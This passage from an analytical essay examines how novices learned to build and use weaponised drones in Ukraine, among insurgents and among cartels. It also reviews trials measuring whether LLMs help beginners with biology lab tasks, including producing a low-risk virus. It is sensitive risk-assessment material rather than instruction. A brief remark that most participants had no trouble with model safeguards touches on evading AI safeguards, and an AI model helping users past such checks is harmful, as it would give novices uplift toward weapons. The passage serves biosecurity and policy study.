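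Stewart's argument was more about munitions than drones. Mosul was full of military explosives and the enemy was often across the street, so the group's crews did not have to make a bomb from scratch or fly far. An attacker in a Western city could easily buy the drone but would have to make the bomb, and the Islamic State and al-Qaeda had both found bomb-making hard to teach, even in person. Stewart's examples included the man who failed to bomb Times Square after training in Pakistan.

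Other analysts were more worried. *Does the Islamic State's use of drones pose a security threat* (Crandall, 2017) reports that in March 2017 the defence publisher Jane's called the group's armed drones a growing threat to the West. In July 2018, Rassler thought others had only just begun to copy the group. By then neither the Islamic State nor anyone it had inspired had used a drone as a weapon in the West.

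Stewart was largely right about where the technique would spread. The places with repeated attacks mostly had an armed organisation and a supply of munitions, and often a war, which were the conditions his argument depended on. He was wrong about the timing in Mosul. He expected strikes to become less frequent because the siege would stop the group from replacing lost drones, but they became more frequent for months before declining. "Core territory" was also too narrow a description of what an imitator needed, since imitators such as Mexican gangs and Myanmar's rebels had no connection to the Islamic State's territory. In August 2018, somebody also tried and failed to kill Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, with an explosive drone in Caracas, far from any battlefield.

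The slow spread to the West does not by itself show that practice was the limit, because a lone attacker there lacks munitions as well as experience and often has an easier weapon to hand. Some would-be imitators must also have failed or given up without anyone noticing. Dass (2026), in *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism*, finds that lone attackers and small cells are increasingly trying to use drones, and argues that detailed online instructions and cheap 3D printers have lowered the technical barrier. Better and cheaper drones could also explain the increase. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know what the failed attackers got stuck on.

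## Drone workshops in Ukraine

In Ukraine it is easier to see where beginners got stuck, because volunteers could discuss their mistakes openly with teachers and reporters. Anyone could get free instructions for assembling an FPV drone, in their own language and from people who wanted them to succeed. If a lack of instructions is the bottleneck, these volunteers should have needed little else.

### How beginners learned

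SocialDrone recruited through a Telegram channel, its instruction video and word of mouth. The Washington Post met some of the recruits. Ivan Bilodid, a 65-year-old energy engineer who had studied physics, watched the video and thought he could work it out. By March 2024 he had sent 12 drones to the front. Yan, who was 13, had worked on four at weekends, with parts his parents helped him buy.

The volunteers built the drones at home and sent them to SocialDrone, where testers flew them and rated them excellent, decent or nonfunctional. By April 2024, SocialDrone had received about 5,000 drones and sent 4,500 of them to the front. Some of the rest may still have been waiting for a test, so these figures don't give a failure rate.

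According to The Christian Science Monitor, SocialDrone's 1,200 volunteers were making 700 drones a week in December 2024. That is about one drone per volunteer every 12 days. The three friends who started the group had made five to ten a week between them, so output per person fell as the group grew. Total output rose because so many people joined, each giving a little spare time.

Maria Berlinska, who had flown reconnaissance drones in the war in 2014, founded Victory Drones, a volunteer project that offered more formal training. About 12,000 people had registered for its online course by early 2024, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine pins hopes on home-made drones to counter Russia*. The course had seven lessons, each with a lecture and a question session that could last more than three hours.

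AIN.Capital (2024) interviewed three people who had taken it. One of them, the photographer Illia Bondar, had never held a soldering iron before. He valued being able to ask anything, because "the stupidest questions are much better than the stupidest failures". Students also sent photographs of their work to a trainer, who told them what to fix. Another student, a network specialist called Ivan, had soldered only a few times, years before, and passed the final check only with his second drone.

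Bondar knew that there were plenty of instruction videos online, but he said in Ukrinform's *Manufacturer of "home" drones* that they lacked live contact with people who could answer questions. Beginners posted pictures of their work in the volunteers' chat groups, and some of it was so bad that instructors stopped it before it reached the testers.

Beginners learned quickly. Vadim Ilchenko, an IT specialist with no drone experience, took about ten hours to assemble his first drone and later needed three. *Ukraine's DIY drone makers are helping fighters on the front lines* (Beardsley, 2025) describes Andrii Yukhno, a former barista at Klyn Drones, the basement workshop in Kyiv, who had learned from online classes and was now teaching newcomers in person. One of them had come from a job at an internet company a couple of weeks earlier, and he already trusted her with some of the soldering.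 These beginners had stayed with the work long enough for reporters to meet them, so they probably learned faster than average. Still, they became useful within weeks when they built a fixed design and somebody checked the result.

Nobody has measured how much of this came from the guides and how much from the teachers. The written guide and the video reached by far the most people, and they were enough to get someone like Bilodid started. Trainers supplied some of the weak tacit knowledge that the guides left out. For example, a trainer can see a fault in a photograph that a beginner may not recognise. The fall from ten hours to three looks more like the effect of practice, though Ilchenko's ten hours included some waiting for deliveries.

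Inspection didn't teach beginners much by itself, but it let the army use their drones before they could build them reliably. When a tester caught a bad drone, it wasted some parts and an evening's work, but without testing it might have failed in front of an enemy or fallen on the crew. The course organisers had also chosen suitable parts and prepared the software in advance. As with the PCR machines that replaced "golden hands" in the laboratory, other people had already supplied much of the skill. To find out how much the instructions could help on their own, we would need to know how well people did with the video but without a trainer, prepared software or a tester.

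### Whether the amateurs were worth the parts

Maksym Sheremet, who founded a centre in Ukraine that repairs and improves drones, thought the government was being populist when it encouraged people to build drones at home. He told The Kyiv Independent that drones from self-taught builders needed testing and repair, and that the builders could cause a shortage of valuable components. He wanted the state to fund private manufacturers instead.

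Prices partly support his point about parts. Ivan paid 2,500 hryvnias for one component when his course began, and it later cost up to 6,000. Another graduate blamed the shortage on the course's publicity. Volodymyr Tulup, a dentist who took the course, said parts on sale in the evening were regularly gone by morning. But factories in Ukraine and Russia were expanding at the same time, so we can't say how much of the shortage the amateurs caused.

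Whether the amateur workshops helped the army depends largely on whether they brought in extra parts or took parts that factories would have used. Suppose a factory turns 1,000 sets of parts into 950 working drones, while amateurs turn them into 800. If the amateurs outbid the factory for a fixed supply, the army loses 150 drones for every 1,000 sets. If their donors pay for 1,000 sets that nobody would otherwise have bought, the army gains 800 drones.

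The real failure rates are unknown, and the amateurs may not have done worse. SocialDrone's head of testing said all its drones got a test flight, unlike more mass-produced ones. One AIN.Capital interviewee had heard from a soldier's daughter that only six in ten state-supplied drones worked. This is hearsay, and volunteers like to compare themselves with the state. Sheremet also had an interest, since he had received no government money and one of his shipments had been stuck at the border.

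Berlinska agreed that home production would never replace industry. She defended the course mainly as a way to find people who would go on to make drones professionally. The aim was to train 20,000, and if only 1 percent of them started businesses, Ukraine would have 200 new manufacturers.

### Chinese parts

Most of the volunteers' parts came from China, as did nearly all the drones Ukraine used at the start of the full-scale war. *Building the Arsenal*, a Snake Island Institute study based on a survey of 30 Ukrainian manufacturers, reports that Ukraine made 3,000 to 5,000 drones in 2022 and imported about 530,000, of which 97 percent were Chinese. Ukrainian production overtook imports in 2023, but factories still relied on foreign components.

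Chinese restrictions made these imports more expensive and less reliable. When DJI suspended direct sales to both Ukraine and Russia in April 2022, the price of one popular model rose by only about 12 percent, from $2,600 to $2,900. Later restrictions were more disruptive. The institute reports that some components tripled in price and that production lines stopped for lack of inexpensive parts. By 2025 Ukrainian firms could assemble nearly every drone component domestically, but often from imported materials and electronics.

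Output still kept growing. *Game of drones*, an analysis by the Polish research centre OSW, estimates that Ukraine produced about 2.2 million drones in 2024 and forecasts more than 4.5 million for 2025. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in May 2025 that China had halted drone deliveries, but OSW found no sign of a halt in the customs data. In *Drones*, a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, Tollast (2025) also thinks that Chinese restrictions may not threaten Ukraine's supply of cheap drones in the near term, though some components cost up to ten times as much from other countries.

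Some Ukrainian drone makers have reduced their reliance on Chinese parts. By April 2025, Vyriy was building drones entirely from Ukrainian-sourced parts. *Ukraine’s Drone Industry Is Breaking Its Dependence on Chinese Parts* (McNabb, 2026) describes new factories for components that Ukraine used to import. When parts are scarce, a country can pay more for years while its firms learn to make substitutes. An insurgent group can often switch materials, as the Afghan bomb-makers did, but it can't easily build a components industry.

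### Money and quality control

SocialDrone put the cost of a home-built drone at about €250. At 700 drones a week, its volunteers needed roughly €175,000 a week, or about €9 million a year, from their own money and from donors. Yukhno, whose workshop also relied on donations, said in late 2024 that ordinary people's involvement had begun to fall.

The state could spend far more. In mid-2023 it dropped value added tax and customs duties on imported drones and parts. OSW reports that the state set aside 775 billion hryvnias, about $18.5 billion, for Ukrainian-made drones in 2025, and added about $5 billion more in July. The army still wanted more drones than it got. OSW estimated that a single brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month and needed about 2,500.

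Quality was uneven, partly because so many workshops built drones in their own way. The Unmanned Systems Forces, the branch of the Ukrainian military that specialises in drones, were using more than 250 different models by late 2025. In December 2024 the government began requiring suppliers to certify their drones. According to OSW, this slowed purchases and created openings for corruption, and in June 2025 the defence ministry launched a website where units could order directly from selected manufacturers. But having many small workshops also had advantages, because they could change a design quickly when a unit asked, and Russia could not stop production by bombing one factory.

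Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months in 2024 and 2025 as a volunteer on an FPV team in eastern Ukraine. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he writes that a "solid quarter" of the drones had a fault that kept them from taking off. Crews usually found the fault only as they prepared to launch. Good instructions had been circulating in Ukraine for at least a year by then, and the army was also buying from professional firms, so a lack of documents can't have been the main cause.

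### Training the pilots

A working drone still needs a pilot. *Teaching the humans in the loop* (Matlack and Gill, 2026), a study published by the London School of Economics in June, describes how Ukraine trains them. Recruits get 51 days of basic military training. Those the army selects for drones then spend about five weeks at a training centre, and many go on to specialise. The Azov Corps, for example, adds three to four weeks of training. Finally, new pilots shadow experienced crews at the front, and the person in charge of this stage considers it the most important.

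Charities do much of the teaching. Three of the largest have trained more than 250,000 people since 2022, in subjects including engineering and mission planning as well as flying. Instructors have to keep learning, and at one centre they practise with experienced operators for two or three days a month.

The best manufacturers also run 24-hour telephone lines. Their staff advise crews, sometimes during an operation, and pass each problem on to the designers. Rashid Rauf gave the leader of the 2005 London bombers the same kind of help from Pakistan, but the drone crews get it from a whole company and nobody has to hide the calls.

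Jajcay says most of the pilots he met had never taken the standard five-week course and had learned on the job. He doubted the quality of the course's graduates and thought a pilot could need months of training to become highly proficient. Someone building drones at home could be useful much sooner.

Matlack and Gill write that the pilot determines up to 80 percent of a mission's success, an estimate from interviews they held in Ukraine between July and September 2025. They call it a common view among their interviewees and in one place attribute it to "Ukrainian military experts", but their footnote cites a single anonymous interviewee, who worked for a drone manufacturer. Manufacturers have some reason to like the figure, because it implies that most failures are the pilot's fault and many manufacturers provide training.

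Such a percentage also has no clear meaning, because each hit depends on both the pilot and the drone, so we can't divide the success between them. We can only ask how many more hits a better pilot or a better drone would have produced.

### How often the drones hit

Jajcay kept count of his own team's results. In 43 percent of sorties, the drone hit the right target and exploded. The rate fell to between 20 and 30 percent when he included missions that the team had to refuse because of weather, technical problems or jamming.

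He also recorded why sorties failed. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31 percent of all sorties. In about 10 percent, the drone hit its target but did not explode. Interference from other drones caused at least 3 percent to fail, and unannounced jamming by the Ukrainians' own side caused about another 3 percent. If these categories don't overlap, they and the successful strikes account for roughly 90 percent of sorties, which leaves about 10 percent for pilot error, flat batteries and all other causes.

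On these figures, perfect pilots could have raised the hit rate from 43 percent to no more than about 53 percent. Without enemy jamming, it would have been about 62 percent, if the jammed drones had otherwise done as well as the rest. The figures come from one team and may undercount pilot error, because Jajcay also says that experienced pilots routinely missed or crashed, and some of those misses may be recorded in other categories. Skill still mattered, since his colleagues could already fly and beginners would have crashed far more often. But the figures suggest that once a team had competent pilots, jamming prevented more hits than the pilots' remaining mistakes did.

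Other published figures measure different things. OSW cites a rise in the accuracy of Ukrainian drones from 30 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024, but also an estimate that 60 to 80 percent of FPV strikes fail to destroy the target. Both could be true because a drone can hit an armoured vehicle without destroying it. DroneXL (2026) reports that the defence ministry counted 819,737 drone strikes confirmed on video in 2025, but this count gives no hit rate without the number of attempts. Breaking Defense (2025) reported one think-tank's finding that drones able to navigate by themselves were three to four times as likely to hit. If so, software is replacing part of the pilot's skill.

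Even a successful strike did not always achieve much, because most of the missions Jajcay's team flew were against targets that another weapon had already hit. He estimated that fewer than 10% of missions succeeded at something only an FPV drone could do. This had more to do with how commanders used the drones than with anyone's ability to build or fly them.

### From kitchens to factories

Some volunteer groups became something like small companies. Andrii Iavorskyi, a video producer in Odesa, sold an inherited flat to start Tricky Drones. A year later, with one paid employee and about a dozen volunteers, it was making around 1,000 drones a month and was on a defence ministry list of suppliers. That is nearly 80 drones per person a month, compared with an average of two to three for SocialDrone's volunteers. Tricky's people probably worked far longer hours, but they also shared a workshop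 and could divide the work.

The number of new companies registering as aircraft makers, most of them in drones, rose from 41 in 2022 to 132 in 2023 and 183 in 2024. Some of Berlinska's students may be among their founders, but nobody seems to have counted. Vyriy, which had helped run the course for amateurs, was one of the country's most successful drone companies by 2025.

The production figures are hard to compare because officials and researchers count different things.

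| Year | Drones made in Ukraine | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3,000 to 5,000 | Estimate in the Snake Island Institute study |
| 2024 | About 2.2 million | All types, OSW |
| 2025 | More than 4.5 million | All types, expected by OSW that October |
| 2026 | 7 million | Forecast in June, Matlack and Gill |
| 2026 | 10 million a year | Zelensky's statement in July |
| 2026 | 8 to 9 million | FPV drones only, Firsov's estimate in November |

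Zelensky said that Ukraine produces 10 million drones a year and was aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year and Is Targeting*). Six weeks earlier, a senior defence ministry official had called four million a year far too few and said that Ukraine could reach 20 million with its allies' help (Korshak 2026, *Ukrainian Military Calls on NATO Allies to Help Build Record 20 Million*). The most recent estimate, from Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, is 8–9 million FPV drones for the year (РБК-Україна, *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*, 27 November). It leaves out bombers, fixed-wing drones and interceptors, so the total for all types would be higher.

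SocialDrone's share was already small in 2024. If the group had kept up the same pace, its output would be about 0.4 percent of Firsov's figure. Home builders mattered most when the army had few other suppliers, and they may also have mattered as a source of people for the industry. Making millions of drones a year required factories and state contracts.

### What a hidden group would lack

The volunteers worked legally, and this affected how they learned as well as what they could buy. A beginner could post a photograph of bad work and let strangers correct it. In an insurgency the same photograph could help the police to find the workshop. Civilians weren't allowed to fly drones themselves, but Victory Drones could test them at a proper range. Soldiers sent back pictures and films that told the builders whether their work had arrived and what it had done. (The workshops did hide from Russia,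 and Klyn's windows were covered with paper.)

The movement could also lose most of the 12,000 people who registered for one course and still have hundreds of builders. A cell of four can't choose the best of several thousand people after seeing their work, and it may not get a second set of parts, which Ivan needed before he passed.

The Ukrainian workshops show that ordinary people can learn to assemble a working drone in weeks when they have clear instructions, suitable parts and someone to check the result. This is strong evidence that assembly needs little rare skill, but much weaker evidence that instructions would be enough for a group without suitable parts or someone to check its work. Because soldiers added the explosives, the volunteers' success doesn't show whether a beginner could learn that part of the work from a document.

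### FPV drones in Africa and Latin America

Films of FPV strikes in Ukraine have spread widely on social media, and since 2024 armed groups on two other continents have started using FPV drones. In July 2024 the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a separatist group in northern Mali, reportedly brought down an army helicopter with one. The FLA carried out 28 drone attacks of all kinds in 2024 and 2025, according to Dutch Caribbean News' *Are ‘low-cost, high-impact’ drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?*. JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the region, reportedly used FPV drones in Burkina Faso in February 2025, and Lawfare describes it as the only armed group in Africa to have made drone attacks in three countries.

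ADF Magazine reports nearly 60 drone attacks by African insurgents in 2025, almost three times the 2024 total, with JNIM and the FLA responsible for more than half. In Latin America, ACLED, an organisation that records political violence, has counted about 670 armed-drone events since 2018. More than 72 percent took place between January 2025 and late August 2026, according to KEYT. Greater Belize Media's *Drones Are Becoming Organized Crime's Weapon of Choice Across Latin America* names Mexico, Colombia and Brazil as the countries where the trend is most advanced.

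These totals cover all armed drones, most of which were probably not FPVs. In Colombia, for example, the defence ministry recorded 61 effective attacks on the security forces in 2024 and 333 in 2025, while ACLED counted 38 and 149. But the United Nations Mine Action Service's *Uncrewed aircraft systems with explosive payloads* (2026) describes mainly adapted commercial drones that drop their explosives, which are closer to what the Islamic State flew in Mosul than to FPVs. Colombian groups were already arming drones in 2019, three years before Russia's full-scale invasion.

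UNMAS attributes much of the armed groups' capability in Colombia to people already in the country. After the 2016 peace agreement, breakaway guerrilla factions recruited former combatants who had learned to handle explosives during five decades of war. The groups could also buy cheap drones and hire technicians. UNMAS thinks the suspension of a ceasefire in March 2024 probably contributed to that year's rise in attacks, which would have changed the groups' reasons to fight rather than their knowledge.

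Some know-how may have come directly from Ukraine. UNMAS cites international reports that members of criminal organisations, mainly Mexicans and Colombians, joined Ukraine's International Legion to get drone training. DroneXL (2025), summarising a War on the Rocks article, says Mexican cartels reportedly sent people to Ukraine to learn to fly armed FPVs. If so, the cartels thought it worth sending members to a war to learn a skill they could watch on video at home. But the reports don't establish how many people went, or whether attacks improved in the places they returned to.

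Finabel (2026), a European military research body, describes drone knowledge passing along a chain from the Middle East to the Sahel. An analyst in Class FM's *How off-the-shelf drones are changing jihadist warfare in West Africa* says foreign fighters have trained jihadist groups there. In Somalia, al-Shabaab and the local Islamic State branch are working with the Houthis to develop their own drones.

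Trainers do not explain everything. The Islamic State's West African branch, which received 13 trainers from the Middle East, used armed drones only ten times between 2024 and early 2026. The FLA made nearly three times as many attacks in 2024 and 2025, and these reports do not say who taught it. The two groups fight different armies in different places, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason not to assume that visiting experts are always what a group was missing.

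Every group needed parts, but commercial drones had been on sale for years before the rise of 2024 and 2025, so their availability can't explain the timing unless falling prices or better models made the difference. Videos could have given all these groups the idea, and perhaps some of the technique. But no group is documented to have learned to use armed FPVs from videos alone, and there is no good account of how most of them did learn. The best-documented routes involve people who already had experience, using drones they could easily buy. But reporters and investigators can trace a trainer or a returning volunteer more easily than a fighter who watched videos and practised, so self-taught pilots may be underreported.

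## Whether AI gives novices more than documents do

Illia Bondar, the photographer who learned to build drones in Ukraine, could have watched plenty of instruction videos, but he wanted someone to answer his questions. An LLM can do part of that job. Readers of a manual have to find the passage that applies to them, whereas an LLM can respond to their situation, explain an unfamiliar word and try again if the first explanation doesn't help. Many LLMs can also examine a photograph of unfinished work and suggest what has gone wrong, as the volunteers' trainers did. Jasper Götting of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio told Transformer that even when all the information is already online, there is "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting it in one answer and having to search for the pieces.

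An LLM should therefore be best at supplying weak tacit knowledge, the things an expert could have written down but left out of the manual. It can help less with physical skill, because it can describe a movement and comment on a picture of the result, but the learner still has to practise. Its mistakes are also less likely to be caught than those in a popular guide, which has thousands of readers, some of whom will notice an error, while a private answer reaches one beginner who may not know enough to doubt it.

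To find out whether the advantages outweigh that problem, researchers have to give LLMs to some beginners and not to others. Nobody could responsibly do this with bombs, so the closest evidence comes from biology, where researchers can set low-risk tasks that require some of the same skills as dangerous ones.

### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, the research non-profit Active Site ran the largest experiment of this kind, a randomised controlled trial with 153 participants (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). None had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of such laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without LLMs. The other 77 could also use the leading LLMs from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic,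 without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

The trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals but no procedures, and they had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. They all had safety training and a four-hour introduction to using LLMs, but nobody taught them laboratory techniques, and the organisers blocked email and messaging so they couldn't ask friends for help. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each result came from. The comparison group had search engines, scientific papers and YouTube, so the trial tested fairly directly whether an LLM adds anything to documents and videos.

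The main measure was whether a person completed the three core tasks out of five, because making a virus from its genetic sequence would require all three.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a low-risk virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
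| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Nine people completed all three core tasks, five with the internet alone and four with LLMs. One more success in the LLM group would have made the two rates almost equal. The designers had planned for a rise in the success rate from about 19 to 40 percent, and experts and forecasters had predicted a rise from 12 to 27 percent. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. It is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit but weak evidence against a moderate one.

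Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimate that LLMs would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 percent of beginners could do such a task with the internet alone, we would expect about 14 percent to do it with an LLM, though the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 26 percent. In this model, the chance that LLMs help at all is about 85 percent. The researchers added this analysis in response to low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than their preregistered comparison.

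The people with LLMs also got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17, presumably from a different division.) This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because nobody reaches the fifth step of a task without passing the first four, so an early lead carries forward. LLMs seem to have helped people get started. For example, the LLM group made its first requests for materials sooner, although it asked for the right ones about as often as the other group.

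The LLM's benefit was clearest in growing cells. The LLM group succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance among all participants, but was significant among the 128 who attended nearly every session. The second comparison is less reliable because having an LLM may have affected who kept coming.

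Both groups nevertheless rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. Hong and colleagues suggest that some laboratory skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are easier to learn from demonstration than from text. The rating compares YouTube with each LLM separately, so it doesn't measure how helpful participants found LLMs taken together. Between weeks two and eight, participants with LLMs became less convinced that the LLMs were helping, while those without them became more convinced that LLMs would have helped.

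Forty percent of the LLM group never uploaded a picture, although help with photographs is one of an LLM's main advantages over a manual. Participants who uploaded more pictures or used the LLMs more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. The LLMs may still have helped, since people who are stuck have more reason to ask for help.

### Wrong advice

A reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, reported in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), complicates some commentators' view that the trial confirmed that practice is what beginners lack. SecureBio and RAND looked closely at the DNA task, the only one of the five in which the LLM group did worse. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to work out at a computer which of the supplied materials to use and how to combine them, which an LLM ought to be good at.

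Of the 77 people with LLMs, 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 completed the task. Rodriguez and colleagues read the participants' notebooks and found that 33 people had used the right materials in their last attempt, four of them with the wrong method. The original analysis counted requests for materials instead. It found that 60 people had requested materials and that 56 of them had requested the right ones, so 44 people seemed to have known what to do but been unable to do it. However, many of the 56 had requested several materials, with the right ones somewhere among them.

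The 65 people who failed therefore fall into three groups. Seventeen never requested any materials, 31 went to the bench with a plan that could not have worked, and 17 had a workable plan but did not succeed with it. On the original count, about 21 percent of those who had the right materials managed the work by hand. On the new count, 41 percent did (12 of 29).

Some participants may have produced bad plans because they ignored good advice or asked muddled questions, but the researchers read the conversations and found that the LLMs frequently gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had noticed the same problem in this task. The 31 people with unworkable plans therefore lacked correct instructions, a more basic need than hand skill, and a good document written for that exact task might have helped them. Students on the Ukrainian drone course avoided this kind of mistake because the organisers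 had chosen suitable parts in advance.

The 41 percent figure probably overstates how often beginners in general would succeed with a workable plan. People who work out the right plan may also be more careful in the manual work, and some of those with bad plans would have failed at that stage anyway. Practice clearly mattered too, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan did not succeed. If all 60 people who requested materials had worked from a good plan and 41 percent had succeeded, about 32 percent of the LLM group would have completed the task, compared with 18 percent of the internet group. This is a rough upper estimate of what better advice could have done at this one step, since it leaves everyone's hand skill unchanged.

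Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered in the trial and answer badly written questions much better. They conclude that a new trial could find more uplift. This seems likely for the DNA task, where so many people failed before the manual work began. However, SecureBio had already argued publicly that lack of practice is a weak barrier, so it had a position to defend. We also can't infer from better answers in a reanalysis how many beginners would follow them successfully.

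### A computer study and a ten-person pilot

LLMs made much more difference in a study that involved no laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy, and the other 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices who used LLMs as for those who had only the internet. Accuracy was just over 17 percent with LLMs and about 5 percent without them, a roughly 3.4-fold difference, and this is the ratio to compare with Active Site's 1.42.

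Both studies mainly used models from the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so better models don't explain the gap between their results. But the tasks were different. In a computer study, the answer is the finished product, so a novice can succeed by submitting what the LLM wrote. In a laboratory, the novice has to turn the answer into a series of actions, and a mistake in any of them can ruin the result.

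For one of the eight sets of problems, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the published paper that the set was based on, and the advantage of having an LLM disappeared. The internet group averaged 0.58 out of 1 and the LLM group 0.53, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers think this happened because participants only had to read the right source, not find it. If so, some of the LLM's benefit on the other problems came from finding information that a good manual could also have supplied. This is only one result, and it is flawed because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions to participants and some of the LLMs refused to answer.

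The study also supports the idea that LLMs help people find faults. Access to LLMs increased the share of answers in which someone corrected a major error by an estimated 37 percentage points, with an interval of about 6 to 67. Few participants seem to have noticed this benefit, since only 12 percent named error detection as the most useful kind of help.

Novices with LLMs did better than experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The experts had no LLMs and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so they might have done better with more time. LLMs alone often outscored the novices using them. On one test, the best model scored 0.49 by itself, while novices with LLMs scored 0.25. People who deferred more to the LLM tended to do better in this study. In the DNA task, though, following an LLM's wrong choice of materials would have made success impossible. A beginner has little way of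 knowing whether deferring to the LLM will help or lead to failure.

Nearly 90 percent of the novices with LLMs gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. Some may have had trouble without mentioning it, so the share who found the safeguards easy to get around could be lower.

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, measured hands-on work but was far too small to show whether AI helped. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to do a three-day task. Five could use only the internet, and five could use both the internet and ChatGPT o1, an older model than most of those in the Active Site trial. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT had made no difference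 and the same four people would have succeeded in either group, random assignment would still have put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group about a quarter of the time.

The second attempt adds little. One more person in the ChatGPT group succeeded, for a total of four. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that one more person in the internet group also succeeded, which would make two, but they give the total as three. Experts stepped in when participants were stuck, which would tend to hide any difference between the groups.

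The pilot is more useful for what the researchers saw. While designing it, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech, but it kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Manuals sometimes describe the wrong model of a machine too, but a reader can check the model on the cover. The volunteers also found video and speech distracting and mostly went back to text. The text-only version that replaced it seemed to avoid the red-button problem, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

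### How quickly people learn laboratory skills

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), SecureBio's scientists argue that people lump together practical skills that take very different amounts of time to learn, and they arrange these skills along a scale. Basic manual techniques take days to learn with a supervisor and weeks without one. Carrying out a whole procedure in the right order, or recognising a common fault, takes weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to different equipment takes months to years, and learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years.

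On this view, the skills that are quickest to learn are a poor defence, because ordinary people routinely acquire them. Jia and colleagues point out that American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that some 7,500 students take part each year in iGEM, an international competition in engineering biology. They accept that expert judgment is a barrier but argue that the simplest ways of causing harm don't require it. The learning times are estimates based on the scientists' combined experience of about 60 years, not measurements.

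The Active Site trial supports them on basic skills. Its designers had expected growing cells to be hard, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the participants who had only the internet did it within eight weeks. Video and repeated attempts evidently replaced a teacher fairly well.

Someone who thinks practice is the limit can answer that most of those degree students had teachers and a laboratory where everything already worked. The same trial also shows that a few basic skills don't get people far, since about 94 percent of participants did not complete the three core tasks, even though they didn't have to obtain their materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project. The staff at Stepnogorsk, a Soviet factory, were trained and had detailed instructions, so they were presumably past the quick end of SecureBio's scale when they started,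 yet the factory took five years to produce an anthrax weapon. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, also concludes that limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill remain significant barriers for non-experts, and describes the laboratory evidence on uplift as mixed.

Much of this disagreement comes from people having different outcomes in mind. Staff at Stepnogorsk were trying to produce a weapon at industrial scale, while SecureBio worries about someone who needs to succeed only once, perhaps crudely. If beginners can learn the manual skills quickly, an LLM would add most by supplying the judgment that normally takes years to develop.

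### Putting expert judgment into words

A study of mathematics tutoring suggests that LLMs can supply some of that judgment by inferring it from examples of what experts do. This is useful because experts often can't explain their own decisions. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave an LLM examples of how expert and novice tutors had replied to children's mistakes, and the LLM wrote out the steps the experts seemed to be following.

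Cho and colleagues tested these steps on people who had never tutored mathematics. They divided them into five groups of 85 to 99 and asked each person to reply to a series of pupils' mistakes. One group had no guidance, one had guidance that earlier researchers had drawn up from interviews with expert tutors, and three had guidance that an LLM had written in different ways. The guidance that the LLM had derived from real conversations brought novices closer to the experts' scores than the interview-based guidance did. Cho and colleagues used an LLM to rate the replies, which might favour an LLM's idea of good tutoring, but they also compared its ratings with those of experienced human tutors, who agreed reasonably well with one another.

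This is evidence that an LLM can turn weak tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge, even when the expert has tried to write it down and left something out. It concerns judgment that people express in words. A transcript captures nearly all of a tutor's reply because the reply is text, but a written record of someone soldering would miss most of what their hands were doing. Films might capture more, but the study did not test them.

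The method also needs a record of experts at work. An LLM company's training data may contain many such records for common activities but very few for secret ones. An organisation that keeps its own records could gain more than a lone beginner. The Islamic State's drone crews, for example, had flight forms with space for notes, and an LLM could read thousands of such notes in an afternoon. Ukrainian manufacturers would have much better material, because they hear about far more failures through their 24-hour telephone lines than any single pilot sees.

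### Models since the trial

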